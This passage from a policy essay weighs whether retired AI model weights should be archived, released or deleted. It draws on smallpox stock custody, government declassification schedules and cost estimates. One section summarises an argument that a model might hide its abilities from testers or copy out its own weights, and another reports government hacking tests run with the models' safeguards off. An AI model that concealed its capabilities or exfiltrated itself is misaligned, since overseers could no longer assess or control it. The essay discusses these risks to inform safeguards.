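WHO's experts would mainly vaccinate patients' contacts and the health workers treating the patients, so the vaccine supply might be enough for a small outbreak that doctors recognized quickly.

Campaigners also argue that the research is no longer needed. In the People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, three groups told WHO's board that a 2011 review had effectively found that the research program was nearing its end, but that the amount of research was growing. According to Third World Network, another of the three groups, independent advisers to WHO later concluded that the program no longer had a compelling public health purpose.

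Finally, destruction would send a moral signal. D. A. Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, wanted the world to treat any later possession of the virus as a crime. This wouldn't stop a government determined to cheat. But a country with a secret stock can now point out that two powers keep the virus openly, and destruction would take away that excuse.

### What research on live virus has delivered

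The United States and Russia, the two custodians, have opposed destruction most firmly. Their best argument is that destroying the known samples would not eliminate unknown ones. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons program, described producing the virus in large quantities, and no outsider can confirm that all of it is gone. If smallpox came back, doctors would need vaccines and drugs that worked against variola itself, and tests that could detect it.

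The US government asked the National Academies for advice before the 2024 Assembly. Their report, *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), concluded that some research with live virus remains essential for the foreseeable future. Between 2020 and 2023, the research program included sequencing 40 samples in Atlanta and 50 at Koltsovo. CDC scientists also used the virus to check diagnostic tests, compare vaccines, and find out whether tecovirimat, the first drug approved for smallpox, works against many strains. VECTOR's new vaccine was licensed in Russia in 2022. The wider work on smallpox countermeasures proved useful in the mpox outbreak that began that year, when doctors used tecovirimat and a vaccine that governments had originally funded for smallpox.

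Research with live variola virus accounts for only part of the progress on smallpox vaccines and drugs. The National Academies report that every smallpox vaccine approved in the United States is made from vaccinia, a much milder relative. In the main studies behind the approval of the drug tecovirimat, researchers infected monkeys with monkeypox and rabbits with rabbitpox. Studies with variola mostly provided supporting evidence and final checks.

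The research goals have also shifted. In 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine work beyond the studies already approved. They were divided on diagnostic tests, but a majority still wanted the virus for developing antivirals, particularly a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. American regulators have since approved one, brincidofovir, but WHO reports that in November 2024 the committee recommended work on more antivirals. It did so because resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in rare mpox patients who needed long treatment. But a custodian can nearly always think of another useful experiment, so "when the research is finished" is a weak deadline for destroying the stocks.

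### How WHO oversees the two collections

Both laboratories must submit their proposals for live virus research every year. The advisory committee, which has members from every WHO region, reviews the proposals, and WHO must give permission before work starts. In 2018 it approved ten continuing projects. The work may take place only in the maximum containment laboratories at the two sites. A WHO-led team inspects these laboratories every two years against a standard covering 16 aspects of laboratory safety, and WHO publishes the results.

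WHO also recommends that no other laboratory hold more than 20 percent of the virus's genome, and that nobody genetically engineer variola or try to produce live virus from DNA. Countries are supposed to write these limits into their own laws. In 2005 the committee approved genetic engineering experiments, but WHO's director-general reversed the decision after protests from member states and campaigners.

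The arrangement depends on the custodians' consent. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Senator Kaine's office (2026) warned in a letter that leaving would increase biosafety and biosecurity risks. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, had already argued in *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) that "we need to open ourselves up to inspection". WHO's inspectors still visited Atlanta from April 27 to May 1, 2026 (WHO, 2026), so inspections have continued for now. The contract or license that allows a model archive to operate should require inspection, so that the duty doesn't end when a government leaves an organization.

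A discovery in 2014 tested the system more severely. Staff at a US government facility found 16 forgotten, decades-old vials that were labeled as variola or looked suspicious. Six contained live virus, including a previously unknown strain. The official list of two collections had therefore been wrong for thirty years through carelessness. The response was good, though. The laboratory in Atlanta sequenced the samples, and staff then destroyed them in front of WHO inspectors and other witnesses.

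The second test came when scientists made horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. WHO's committee heard about the work in 2016, and a journal published it in January 2018. The work showed that destroying the smallpox collections would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. The National Academies reached the same conclusion, because variola's genome is public. The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* calls this ironic, since destruction in 1996 would have come before anyone had sequenced the virus. This seems mistaken, because scientists had published complete sequences by 1994.

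The possibility of synthesizing the smallpox virus weakens the arguments for both destroying and keeping the stocks. Destroying them would achieve less than it once could, but keeping them also matters less if scientists could re-create the virus in an emergency. The remaining samples would still be the easiest source of the virus for a thief.

### Häggström's case for deleting a model

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues for destroying AI models, at least in extreme cases. He imagines that a model has been on sale for some time when somebody discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. He argues that this could easily happen because tests before release are poor. A capable model might hide its abilities from testers, and users have kept finding new abilities in models months after their release. The company would then have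 to shut the model down quickly. Keeping the weights might be reckless, since an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models' weights.

A reader of his essay suggested keeping such a model in an offline, maximum-security facility, where safety researchers could find out how and why it became dangerous. The reader also proposed a date for permanent deletion. The case for keeping the model is much like the case for keeping variola. Researchers might learn why the tests missed the ability and whether newer models share it, and they could test a new safeguard on the dangerous model itself. As with the milder pox viruses, a weaker model would be good enough for much of this work.

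Offline storage addresses part of Häggström's worry. A stored model can't copy itself, because it does nothing until somebody runs it, and other AI systems can't reach a disk in a safe through the internet. But people could still steal the disk, and the danger remains whenever researchers run the model. If no facility could withstand the likely attackers, deletion would be better, and a developer should be free to choose it. A promise to preserve weights should state this exception clearly.

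### Hacking tests of models now on sale

Developers now sell models that come uncomfortably close to Häggström's hypothetical one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

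By December the institute had a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in every time they completed a run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
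|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The range had taken five months to build. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI defines a "Critical" model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

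The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what a customer could do. But switching them off makes the test more relevant to an archive, because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards too.

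OpenAI will presumably retire both models within a few years, and retirement won't make the weights any less capable. Whether they will still be unusually dangerous depends on what everyone else can download by then. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Suppose that this gap holds and that OpenAI retires GPT-6.2 Astra after 16 months, as it did GPT-5. Anyone could then have downloaded an equally capable model for:

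16 − 7 = 9 months, to 16 − 4 = 12 months

In that case, theft from an archive would add little to the danger. But AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps in ability since April 2026. If open-weight models took two years to do so, GPT-6.2 Astra would still be more dangerous than any freely available model when it retired.

### Where models differ from the virus

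The virus has become more dangerous with time, because each year fewer living people have been vaccinated. Most AI models become less dangerous, because companies repair the software flaws that a model could exploit, defenders get better tools, and other models match their abilities. Dangerous knowledge of biology may be an exception, since human immune systems can't be updated as easily as software.

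An expiration date for archived models seems badly timed, because the risk from theft is usually greatest in the first year or two. A model that the archive has guarded for ten years may be nearly harmless when the date arrives. A custodian that can't protect a model through those early years should delete it immediately, but one that can will usually have little reason to delete it later. Repeatedly postponing destruction, which looks weak in the case of smallpox, could therefore be a sensible policy for models.

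Deleting a model also destroys more of the historical record than destroying a virus sample does. Scientists sequenced the vials found in 2014 before destroying them, so they kept most of the information they wanted. No comparable description of a model is both complete enough for research and safe to publish, because the weights are themselves the information. A developer that has to delete a model should at least deposit its hash, test reports, system prompts and harmless sample answers with an archive.

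Retraining a deleted model is only roughly comparable to synthesizing the virus. A laboratory that built variola from its published genome would get essentially the same virus. A company that trained a new model on similar data would get similar abilities but different weights, so it could recreate the danger without recovering the model that historians wanted. Deletion still offers some protection, because training a frontier model costs far more than copying a stolen file. The expense would stop most criminals but would hardly stop a large state with its own AI industry.

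Custody of AI models is harder to check than custody of smallpox samples because model files can be copied perfectly. Inspectors in Atlanta can count the virus samples, and the reposted CDC report lists 360 distinct ones. Counting model files would not reveal that somebody had copied one.

For the same reason, nobody can fully verify a deletion. A witness can watch a technician wipe a disk but can't know whether another copy exists. No equivalent of a proof of retrievability can show that a developer no longer has a file. When the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum delete its face recognition models, it relied on a sworn statement from the company. The smallpox inspectors face a milder version of this problem, as the forgotten vials showed.

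Encryption helps with copies that have never been readable outside the developer's control. If all five keyholders in the escrow terms suggested earlier destroy their shares in front of witnesses, the encrypted file is useless unless at least three of them secretly kept copies of their shares. Checking for the developer's own working copies would still require a search of its servers and backups, backed by heavy penalties for lying.

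The World Health Assembly is the hardest part of the smallpox arrangement to reproduce for AI models. It has failed for decades to agree on a date for destroying the stocks, but every member country can take part, and the custodians have to defend themselves in public. No international body has the authority to decide whether a company should keep or delete a model, so for now the decision is largely the developer's, and its motives may be mixed. A company facing lawsuits over a model's behavior could declare the model too dangerous to keep and delete it, which would also destroy evidence.

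Separating shutdown from deletion would reduce this problem. A developer that discovers an extreme ability in a model should be able to stop it and take every copy offline within hours, without asking permission. The developer could then have 30 days to show a small panel, with at least one security expert and one independent scientist, that no available facility can guard the weights. Courts would need a chance to object to deletion if the model were evidence in a case. If an attack were already under way, the developer could delete the model first and explain afterward, with its logs open to the panel.

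## Closure periods and declassification schedules

Governments usually withhold an important but dangerous record from the public for a set time, called a closure period, and then open it. They rarely destroy it. A closure period doesn't depend on a request from the owner, as a publisher's embargo does, and it ends on a known date, whereas release from escrow depends on a trigger event. An archive of AI models could use a similar rule to decide when, if ever, to publish a retired model's weights.

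### British government files and the US census

Britain opened most government files after 50 years until January 1, 1968, when a 30-year rule took effect (The National Archives, *History of the Public Records Acts*). A later review recommended 15 years, but the government chose 20, which it considered a better balance between openness, cost and the protection of sensitive information (UK government, *Government response to the 30-year rule Review*). Parliament passed the change in 2010, and departments phased it in from 2013 to 2022 by transferring two years' worth of files each year (The National Archives, *20-year rule*). Departments must transfer files to the archive within 20 years, but they can apply to keep a file longer or to transfer it closed.

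American census returns stay closed for 72 years, except to the people named in them and their heirs. The head of the Census Bureau and the national archivist agreed on this in 1952. Nobody has found a document that explains the number. The best guess, according to NPR's *The U.S. census's 72-year confidentiality rule has a strange history* (2022), is that officials reused the gap between the 1870 census and 1942, when the archives received its returns.

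The agreement nearly collapsed in 1972, when the Census Bureau argued that its promise of confidentiality was permanent. The attorney general overruled the bureau, according to the U.S. National Archives' *Census Records* (2022). In late 1973 the archives opened the 1900 returns, but only to approved researchers, who had to work on its premises and could copy almost nothing. It lifted these restrictions in 1977, and Congress wrote the 72-year closure period into law in 1978. The restrictions resembled controlled access, which seems a sensible step between closing a model and publishing it.

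### Automatic declassification in the United States

National security secrets follow a schedule that Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set out. No successor appears to have replaced it. It works in stages:

1. An official who classifies information sets a date or event for opening it. The default is 10 years and the normal maximum is 25.
2. Historically valuable records become declassified automatically on December 31 of their 25th year, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency can exempt information in nine categories, such as codebreaking and war plans still in force, but it has to give a year's notice, and a panel from several agencies can refuse.
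3. Exempt records open after 50 years, unless they would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Agencies can propose other exceptions in extraordinary cases.
4. Whatever remains opens after 75 years, unless the panel approves a further exemption.

Anyone can ask for a review before these dates if they can describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, and they can appeal a refusal to the same panel. The order also forbids officials from keeping information secret to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. An archive of models should adopt the first two prohibitions. The third would be harder to apply, since protecting a developer from competitors is one of the main reasons for keeping weights closed.

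Nuclear weapons information follows different rules, set by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Weapon design information is secret from the moment it exists and has no automatic opening date, so it stays secret until officials declassify it. The reasoning is that a working bomb design from 1955 would still work today. A model very good at designing biological weapons might belong in this category, while one good at finding flaws in the software of 2026 probably would not.

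### Backlogs, cost and over-classification

In practice, declassification can fall behind schedule. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, expects to finish reviewing its high-priority files from 1996 to 2002 by the end of 2029. It will not start on lower-priority files until then, when those from 1983 will be at least 46 years old.

American appeals are slower still. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) says that the panel decided 14 appeals that year and closed 44 for other reasons, while 34 new ones arrived. About 1,200 were waiting. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take:

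1,200 ÷ (14 + 44 − 34) = 50 years

The panel declassified at least part of 26 of the 33 documents in those 14 appeals. It fully released one set, on American involvement in Laos in 1961, that had been entirely secret. Requesters choose documents they think agencies are wrong to withhold, so the share is a poor guide to classified documents in general, but it does suggest that agencies withhold many harmless ones. Even records on high-profile subjects are not always reviewed quickly. In September 2026, 25 years after the attacks, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) was still calling for a review of the 9/11 Commission's summary of presidential briefings, a document of only 7,000 words.

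Declassification is slow partly because a document often contains information from several agencies, and each has to approve its release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* calls this an endless loop of referrals. It adds that the last government-wide count of classification decisions dates from 2017, when officials made 58,501 new ones and repeated existing ones in other documents 49 million times. The costs are also uncertain. infoDOCKET gives an official estimate, from the 2017 report, of $18.39 billion for the whole classification system. But agencies' reported spending on security clearances fell from $1.5 billion to $300 million in two years and then more than tripled, and the oversight office can't tell whether any of these changes were real.

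Digital records will make the backlog far worse. Canning and Jaillant (2025), in *AI to review government records*, estimate that Britain's Cabinet Office alone holds at least 12.9 billion pages. Someone who read a page a minute, eight hours a day for 220 days a year, would need:

12,900,000,000 ÷ (60 × 8 × 220) ≈ 122,000 years

Governments are turning to AI. The Cabinet Office has used it to pick out the records worth keeping, and by June 2024 the US State Department had put 450,000 diplomatic cables through an AI-assisted declassification review. But faster review may not make more records public, and Dent (2026) warns in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that agencies might end up withholding even more.

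An archive of models would avoid most of this because it would have dozens of models to review instead of billions of pages. A panel of outsiders need not cost much either. In Britain, members of the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives considered 1,076 requests to keep files longer and 740 disclosure cases in a year, for total pay of £101,808, according to its *22nd Annual Report 2024-25*. They seriously challenged 9 percent of the disclosure cases. Either departments are usually right or the council is too deferential, and in any case it can only advise.

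### AlexNet, Grok and other delayed releases

AI developers have published a few older systems after a delay, but without anything as firm as a schedule.

| System | First appeared | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (code) | 2012 | March 2025 | More than 12 years |
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months |
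| Grok-2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | About a year |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 | Apparently still unpublished |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No date | Unknown |

AlexNet, an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto, helped start the current boom in neural networks. The Computer History Museum in California asked for the original code in 2020. It needed permission from Google, which had bought the inventors' company. The two spent five years arranging the release, even though the code was harmless and long out of date and everyone involved seems to have been willing. An archive that negotiated each release separately could expect similar delays, so archives should settle the terms of release when they receive a model.

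Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in February 2025 that the company would publish each Grok model once its successor was fully out, and that Grok 2 would follow within a few months, when Grok 3 was stable. xAI published Grok 2 in August, somewhat late, and Musk then said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. That date passed in February 2026, and xAI does not appear to have released the weights. Its record is still better than that of most developers of closed models, but xAI alone decides what "stable" and "about six months" mean. Altman's remark that OpenAI might one day release GPT-4 as a museum artifact is vaguer still, because it includes no date or condition.

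GPT-2 is the most useful precedent of the group. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions while it watched for misuse. In August 2019, two young researchers published their own model of the same size. After that, keeping the original closed protected very little, and OpenAI published it in November.

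### Three rules for releasing archived weights

An archive of models could adopt one of three rules, or combine them.

- Under a fixed date, it publishes the weights a set number of years after launch. The clock should not start at retirement, because the developer could then delay release by keeping the model on sale to a handful of customers.
- Under a review by experts, a panel decides whether the remaining risks justify keeping the model closed. If it refuses, it gives reasons and sets a date to look again. The American order lets agencies turn down a repeat request within two years, which seems a reasonable interval here too.
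- Under a capability test, the archive may publish a model once open-weight models of equal ability are already public.

The executive order contains a limited version of the third rule. Certain information about foreign nuclear programs normally becomes public when comparable information about the American program does, on the logic that a secret isn't worth guarding once people can get equivalent information elsewhere.

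For AI models, the test has to compare dangerous skills one at a time, since a public model might be better at mathematics and worse at virology. Testers should also remove the safeguards from both models first, as anyone who downloads the weights can do. Even then, a tie may be misleading. Suppose that each model solves half of 500 biology tasks. Chance could hide a true difference of roughly:

2 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.063, or 6 percentage points

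The panel should therefore decide beforehand how large an advantage it could tolerate. It should also not count stolen models as public equivalents. Otherwise, a thief could cause the archive to be opened by leaking a similar model.

### Claude Opus 4 under each rule

Claude Opus 4, retired in June 2026, is a good test case because it was not obviously harmless. Anthropic launched it in May 2025 with extra safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons.

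The British rule would open the model in 2045, the American one on December 31, 2050, and the census rule in 2097. All three fixed dates are probably much too late for a model whose abilities will soon be ordinary, but they would be too early if the model turned out to have a dangerous skill that nobody could defend against.

A panel that met at retirement would have seen Anthropic's safety tests and the company's own doubts about biology. I expect it would have refused to release the model and scheduled another review for 2028. That decision would be defensible, but a panel gets blamed for a bad release and seldom for an unnecessary delay, so it might well make the same decision every two years.

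The capability test depends on how far open-weight models trail the closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate was four to seven months. Taking the whole range, open-weight models should have caught up with Claude Opus 4 between:

May 2025 + 3 months = August 2025, and May 2025 + 7 months = December 2025

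Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the gap was about a year. Even that gap would put the date at May 2026, just before the model was retired, so the model would very likely pass today on general ability and hacking.

The gap is less certain for biology, which neither estimate covers. It could be longer, because some developers remove dangerous biological material from the training data of their open-weight models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The archive should keep the model closed until someone runs the comparison for biology. Open-weight models may also take longer to pass the newest models, which have made large jumps in hacking ability.

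The capability test also has a weakness, because one reckless developer can loosen the standard for everyone. If a company publishes a model that can design a virus, the test would let the archive publish another. The second release adds less danger than the first, but it may add some, because two models can make different mistakes and a criminal could use each to check the other. For the most dangerous skills, a public equivalent should not be enough by itself to justify release.

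### Irreversible release and later techniques

The executive order lets officials make a released document secret again only if, among other things, they can reasonably recover it without drawing attention to it. Nobody could meet that condition for weights that thousands of people had downloaded. Releasing a model ten years late inconveniences historians for those ten years, less so if they have controlled access in the meantime, whereas releasing it too early could do permanent harm. So if a reviewer of a model fails to answer, the archive should keep the model closed. This reverses one of the order's defaults, under which an agency loses its say over a record if it makes no decision within a year of the national declassification center referring the record to it.

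Later techniques, such as better fine-tuning, might also uncover skills in old weights that every test missed. This is a strong objection to a fixed date, which takes no account of such discoveries. It is a weaker objection to the capability test, because the same techniques would usually improve the public models too, unless the old model learned something from training data that the public models never saw. Waiting a year after a model passes and then retesting it with the newest methods would catch some of these cases. For Claude Opus 4, this would move the earliest date to between August and December 2026, assuming it also passed on biology.

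While a model is closed, its developer could offer a substitute. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that developers of frontier models publish a small "analog" of each one within three months of launch, trained on the same data but 0.5 to 5 percent of the size. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost under $100,000. In the experiments they cite, methods for correcting a small model's behavior often worked on larger ones. Interpretability researchers could do a lot with an analog, but it would be of little use to a historian or an auditor because it would give different answers from the model people used.

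### Trade secrets and personal data

Danger, trade secrets and personal data also justify closure for different lengths of time. Claude Opus 4 may already be no more dangerous than public models, but its weights would still reveal Anthropic's design to competitors. That information might be outdated in five or ten years, though the law sets no time limit on trade secret protection. Any personal data in the weights could matter for as long as those people live, and someone who was 20 in 2025 may live into the 2080s or beyond.

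With paper files, an archivist can black out a name and release the rest. The American panel did something similar with six of the documents it reviewed in 2024. An archivist can't do this with model weights, so the whole file must stay closed until the longest applicable closure period ends. Applied strictly, this rule would keep nearly every closed model shut until the end of the century. It would also be stricter than current practice, since companies publish open-weight models trained on much the same web pages. A panel could reasonably release a model if determined testers had failed to extract private facts from it.

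The best arrangement would make the capability test a minimum requirement and leave the decision to the panel, which would also weigh the trade secrets and personal data. A fixed date would still be useful as a deadline for the panel to release the weights or publicly explain why not. If Claude Opus 4 were still closed in 2045, for example, the panel should have to give its reasons, but the weights should not be released automatically. Documents about the model can follow an ordinary schedule because archivists can redact them. System prompts and usage policies could open at retirement, and test reports could open after 20 years with any dangerous instructions redacted.

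## How the precedents compare on custody, governance and cost

The table compares ten custodians from the earlier sections. OAIS and emulation have no rows because they are methods that any of the ten could use.

| Case | Who holds the material | What compels deposit | Who decides on access | Who pays | Security possible | If the custodian fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own files | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nothing | The developer | The developer | High | Creditors or a buyer get the weights |
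| Volunteer torrents | Anyone with enough disk space | Nothing | Nobody | Volunteers | None | Another volunteer with a full copy carries on |
| Software Heritage | A project hosted by Inria, plus mirrors | Nothing, since it copies public code | Almost everything is open | French public bodies, sponsors, grants | Moderate | The mirrors still have copies |
| Legal deposit | National and university libraries | Law | The library, within the law | Mostly taxpayers | Moderate | The state has to name another library |
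| Software escrow | A commercial agent | A contract | The contract, then an arbitrator or judge | Usually the customer | High if offline | Another agent may take over |
| CLOCKSS | Twelve libraries | A contract | A board of publishers and libraries | Publishers and libraries | Moderate | The libraries still have copies |
| Internet Archive | A nonprofit | Nothing | The Archive, within copyright law | Donors and paying libraries | Moderate | Nobody has a duty to take over |
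| Federal research data centers | Statistical agencies | Law, for census and tax records | The agency that owns the data | Taxpayers and user fees | High | The government keeps the data, but access may stop |
| Smallpox stocks | Two government laboratories | Nothing binding; WHO persuaded other laboratories | WHO reviews every project | The United States and Russia | Very high | The other laboratory still has its collection |
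| Closed government records | Agencies, then national archives | Law | The agency, with appeals to a panel | Taxpayers | Very high | Another public body inherits them |

### Where the durable precedents agree and conflict

National libraries and archives have lasted longest, and they do not depend on the owner's goodwill when the material stops earning money, because the law has already obliged the publisher or department to hand it over. The British Library's *Legal deposit framework 2023–30* describes the aim as storing the national published output permanently, which no company in the table could credibly promise. CLOCKSS gets a similar result by contract, as it did with the publisher of *Heterocycles*.

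The durable custodians also have funding that no single depositor can cut off. Taxpayers support most of them, and CLOCKSS spreads its costs among many publishers and libraries.

The precedents differ on how many copies to keep and for how long. CLOCKSS keeps twelve copies, mainly to guard against loss, while WHO reduced dozens of smallpox collections to two, mainly to prevent escape. A British deposit library must keep at least one version of every work, but the World Health Assembly still officially intends to destroy the virus. An archive of models would need both kinds of rule and would have to decide at deposit which one applies to each model.

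Security and independence are the hardest requirements to reconcile. Both custodians with very high security are governments, which tend to decide for themselves who gets access. Smallpox is a partial exception, because WHO approves research in laboratories it does not own. That separation between guarding the material and approving research on it is probably the most useful precedent in the table for anyone designing an archive of dangerous models.

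### Johnson and Obradovich's four proposals

Johnson and Obradovich (2024) made the best-known proposals for retired models in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (*Nature Communications*). They want to balance developers' reasonable interest in restricting old models with the models' value to history and science. The essay on vale.rocks describes four proposals and expresses doubt that most of them would work.

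The first is to protect developers from penalties for keeping outdated models available. Vale.rocks doubts that lawmakers would agree, because many early models lack proper safeguards and governments are moving toward tighter control. Even with legal protection, a company would have little incentive to keep a model that might embarrass it. Complete immunity would also be a mistake, because it could cover a company that kept selling a model it knew to be harmful. A narrower rule protecting only supervised access for registered researchers would be easier to defend.

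Under the second proposal, developers would run an old model on request, and the user would pay for the computing and the monitoring. Johnson and Obradovich expect the price to deter people without a good reason. It would deter some, but whether someone pays depends more on their budget than on their purpose, which is one reason vale.rocks objects to the fee.

The third is a public or third-party host, which could run many models more cheaply than each developer could alone. According to Vale.rocks, though, there may never be enough demand to pay for one. Wolfrath and colleagues' survey of biomedical research gives some idea of the demand. Commercial models available only through an API made up 78 percent of all mentions, and three models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, made up 57 percent. A host could therefore serve a large share of these researchers with few models.

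Researchers may need old models less to reproduce future papers. In *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026) advise scientists to keep language models "off the data path" where possible. Later researchers need the model if it read every record itself, as GPT-4o did for Wolfrath's group, but if it wrote a program to analyze the data, they need only the program. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help with papers already published or serve historians and auditors, who want to study the model itself.

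The fourth proposal is open release, which vale.rocks also prefers but does not expect companies to choose. Publishing weights can attract talented staff and free publicity, but the largest developers already have plenty of both. Upadhyay and colleagues would not rely on incentives. They would make release compulsory for the small "analog" models they propose, using existing laws such as the US Export Control Reform Act, but the retired models themselves would stay with their developers.

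### A yearly budget for 50 models

To estimate the cost of a shared host, suppose an archive holds 50 retired models of two terabytes each, with one copy at a research site and two offline copies in vaults elsewhere. The budget uses the earlier prices of two cents per gigabyte per month and $3 per chip per hour. The other figures are rough assumptions, including an average of $180,000 per employee with benefits.

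Storing three copies of everything costs:

50 × 2,000 gigabytes × 3 × $0.02 × 12 = $72,000

For computing, the archive needs at least 11 chips to run one model. Servers commonly have eight chips each, so it would take two servers:

16 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $420,000

A public cloud might not be secure enough for closed weights, in which case the archive would need its own machines. Cloud rental prices are still a fair guide to what those machines would cost.

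| Item | What it covers | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Three copies of each model | $72,000 | 2% |
| Computing | 16 chips, available all year | $420,000 | 10% |
| Security | One guard post staffed at all hours, three specialists, vault rent, break-in tests by outsiders | $1,350,000 | 32% |
| Staff | Four engineers, two archivists, three output checkers, two administrators, a director | $2,160,000 | 51% |
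| Legal advice and insurance | | $200,000 | 5% |
| Total | | $4,202,000 | 100% |

Salaries are the largest cost, and together with the guards and security specialists they make up nearly three quarters of the total. The security figure is the least certain. It might pay for enough protection to stop a criminal gang, but protection against a leading state's hackers could cost several times as much.

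Advocates of preservation put the cost of storing a model at a few hundred dollars a year, or perhaps $10,000 over thirty years with backups. The first figure is right for a single copy, which costs $480 a year. At that price, three copies would cost about $43,000 over thirty years, so the second figure is too low, though slower storage is cheaper and prices may fall. Storage is only a small part of an archive's whole budget, which comes to about $84,000 a year per model. A developer can keep a model for a few hundred dollars a year because it already employs the necessary guards and engineers.

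Most of the cost hardly depends on the number of models. A 51st model would add $1,440 a year for storage, plus some engineers' time for the first tests, and an archive of ten models would cost almost as much as one of 50. This is a good reason to build one archive instead of one per developer or country. The cost would rise much more if the archive kept many versions of each model from different stages of training. Keeping ten extra versions of each model in all three places would add $720,000 a year.

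Anthropic's point that costs grow with the number of models holds for models that are always running. Running all 50 models continuously would cost about $14.5 million a year for chips alone. An archive can avoid this cost by loading one model at a time and making researchers wait. The two servers could give each model an average of 175 hours a year, less the time spent switching models.

User fees could not pay for this. In Wolfrath's survey, the mentions of models already or soon to be retired came to 3,715. Suppose that one in 50 led to a request in a given year, and that each request took 20 hours:

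3,715 ÷ 50 × 20 hours ≈ 1,500 hours

$4,202,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ $2,800 an hour

A typical project would cost $56,000, about seven times the first-year fee at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Other fields would add users, but demand would have to be several times higher before fees became reasonable. Vale.rocks is therefore right that a commercial host would struggle. A host may still be worth building, since few libraries would survive on what their readers could pay.

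### Developers keep the weights under outside audit

The cheapest design leaves the weights with their developers and has an outsider check that the weights still exist, using something like the proof of retrievability described earlier. A body with four employees could probably run the checks for under $1 million a year. A levy on developers in proportion to revenue could fund the body. Its board should choose the auditors and publish the results. The board should include members from libraries, universities and a standards body, but none from the developers.

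OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that the underlying accord is nonbinding. Checking retired weights would add little to these auditors' work, but there is no sign that anyone has asked for it.

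An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and this is the main conflict of interest. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill on the most capable models, would bar a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. A levy is better because the bill would still let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

The most likely failure is the developer's bankruptcy. The auditor could confirm that every file was intact on the company's last day and still have no power over what the creditors did with them. The auditor would also discover a deletion only after it had happened. A contract naming a successor would help in a bankruptcy, and heavy penalties might deter unapproved deletion. Under this design, researchers would get access only if the developer chose to offer it.

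### A nonprofit consortium holds the weights in escrow

A consortium of libraries and universities could hold the weights under the escrow terms suggested earlier. It could begin with sealed deposits, which need no chips or output checkers, and open a research facility later. An endowment is the safest way to fund it. If the archive can spend 4 percent of its endowment each year, the full budget requires:

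$4,202,000 ÷ 0.04 ≈ $105 million

That is $2.1 million per model, which developers could pay when they deposit the model. This is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but much too large for a group of libraries to raise from membership fees.

The joint board in those escrow terms would decide on release, and a separate panel with no developers on it would approve research projects. The main conflict of interest, which Software Heritage's funding also raised, is that developers would be paying for research on their own models. Even with an endowment, managers would want to please a developer to get its next model.

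If this design fails, the most likely reason is that nobody deposits anything. The incentive problem that vale.rocks raises against Johnson and Obradovich applies fully here, and a nonprofit cannot compel developers to deposit models. Lawmakers could provide something in return, as patent law does for inventors who deposit microorganisms. For example, they could offer the first proposal's protection from penalties only to developers that deposit their models and give researchers access through the consortium. Large customers and public funders could also require deposit in their contracts. Without such incentives or requirements, the consortium might spend years holding only open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

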